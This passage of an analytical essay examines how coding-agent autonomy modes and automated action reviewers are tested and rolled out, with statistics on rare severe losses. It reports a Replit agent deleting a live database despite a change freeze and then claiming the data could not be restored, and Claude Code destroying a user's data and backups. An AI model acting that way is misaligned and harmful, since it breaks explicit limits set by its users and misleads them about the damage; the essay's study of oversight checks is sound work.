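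Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, made its version of Auto-review the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a test set of 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of the company's own work, plus artificial dangerous cases. They report that the check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted, but they give no miss rate. A check that blocked actions at random could have the same 4 per cent block rate, so that rate is little evidence of safety.

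GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of Autopilot, a mode in which Copilot's agents approve their own actions. The announcement contains no error rates or harm figures, though GitHub may have measured both without publishing them. Users see a warning before they first turn the mode on.

### What one deleted database does to an average

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and its development work used the same database as the live product. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent wrote that it couldn't be restored.

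Measuring one such deletion against all of Replit's sign-ups gives a misleadingly low rate. A security executive quoted in CPO Magazine puts sign-ups at 30 million, but most of those people never give an agent access to a live business database.

A single severe accident can raise the average loss far more than the accident rate. If a test of 100,000 sessions includes 20 minor accidents that cost $100 each, the average loss is 2 cents per session. One deleted database that costs $1 million would raise the accident rate from 20 to 21 per 100,000 sessions, but it would raise the average loss about 500-fold, to $10.02.

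If the true rate of such deletions is one per 100,000 sessions, a test of that size has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. The company would then report an average loss of 2 cents when the true average is about $10. By the rule of three, it would need 300,000 sessions without a deletion to show that the rate is no higher than one per 100,000. Anthropic's miss rate has a similar limitation, because a lost afternoon's work and a destroyed production database count equally.

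One deletion under a new mode wouldn't show that the old mode was safer. Before auto mode existed, Claude Code had already destroyed two and a half years of a user's data, along with the backups (OECD, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, 2026). But a single case can show how an accident happened. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its tools for restoring data and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage from a mistake even if nobody knows how often the agent makes one.

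### Launching in stages

A company with weak evidence can also release a feature gradually and learn from each stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company used auto mode internally and then offered it to Team plan customers in March as a research preview. All users could choose it by July, and it became the default on individual and team plans in August. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) reports that an update on 25 September made it the default on every plan.

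There is a good case for this approach. Waiting for a larger test would have left people who skip approvals with no check, and real overeager actions are too rare to collect quickly without real users. Releasing the feature in small stages also limits the damage if it is worse than expected.

A rollout stage provides evidence only if it is large enough. Suppose serious losses normally occur in one session in 10,000, and a new mode triples that rate. A company that compares 10,000 sessions in each mode should expect one loss in the old mode and three in the new, and has only about a 4 per cent chance of a significant result. With 100,000 sessions in each, it should expect 10 losses and 30, and has about an 85 per cent chance. If it stops there, the new mode will have caused about 20 extra losses, rather than the 2,000 expected over ten million sessions.

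Early users can also be unrepresentative. The ordinary and overeager actions in Anthropic's March tests came from its own employees, who probably understand the agent better than most customers do. Virginia had a similar problem when it tested its traffic rule at the intersections where turning on red looked safest.

Users can leave auto mode with a keystroke, and Anthropic can restore the old default, but neither step recovers deleted data. A staged rollout therefore works better alongside fixed limits on what the agent can do. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can write rules that block particular tools in every mode, and auto mode won't automatically approve commands it recognises as deleting critical folders. Administrators can switch auto mode off for a whole organisation. GitHub added a comparable control for Copilot in June 2026, a few months after the Autopilot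 preview (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

Anthropic has told users when a single session returns to manual approval, but it still hasn't published how many serious losses, or what increase in their rate, would make it withdraw auto mode as the default.
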